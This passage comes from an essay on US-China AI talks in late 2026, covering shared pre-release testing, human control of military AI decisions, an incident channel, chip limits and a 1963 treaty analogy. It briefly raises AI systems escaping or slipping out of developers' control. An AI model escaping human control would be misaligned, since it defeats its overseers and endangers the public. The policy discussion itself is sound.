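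On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, by his account, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that claim needs better confirmation. It isn't clear whether officials have exchanged any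 testing methods yet. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel had not yet been settled.

Trump told business and political leaders in Shenzhen that America would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI, and Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting. This combination is fairly close to Amodei's recommendation to talk to China about safety while limiting its access to chips. China kept talking despite the restrictions, so trying to preserve a lead doesn't rule out all cooperation.

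But the talks have not tested whether a lead improves safety, because neither government has given up any of its lead or agreed to delay any model. A promise to involve humans in military decisions is hard to check and wouldn't stop either country from building a system that could escape. The incident channel could be more useful against the danger Adler describes, since it might give America early warning that a Chinese project had lost control of its AI, if Chinese officials were willing to admit it.

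Small agreements sometimes lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and two months later they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance. Amodei wants to model a speed limit for AI on the later treaties that capped missiles. But The New Indian Express notes that satellites could count missiles, while nobody has yet built an instrument that measures how fast another country's AI is improving itself.
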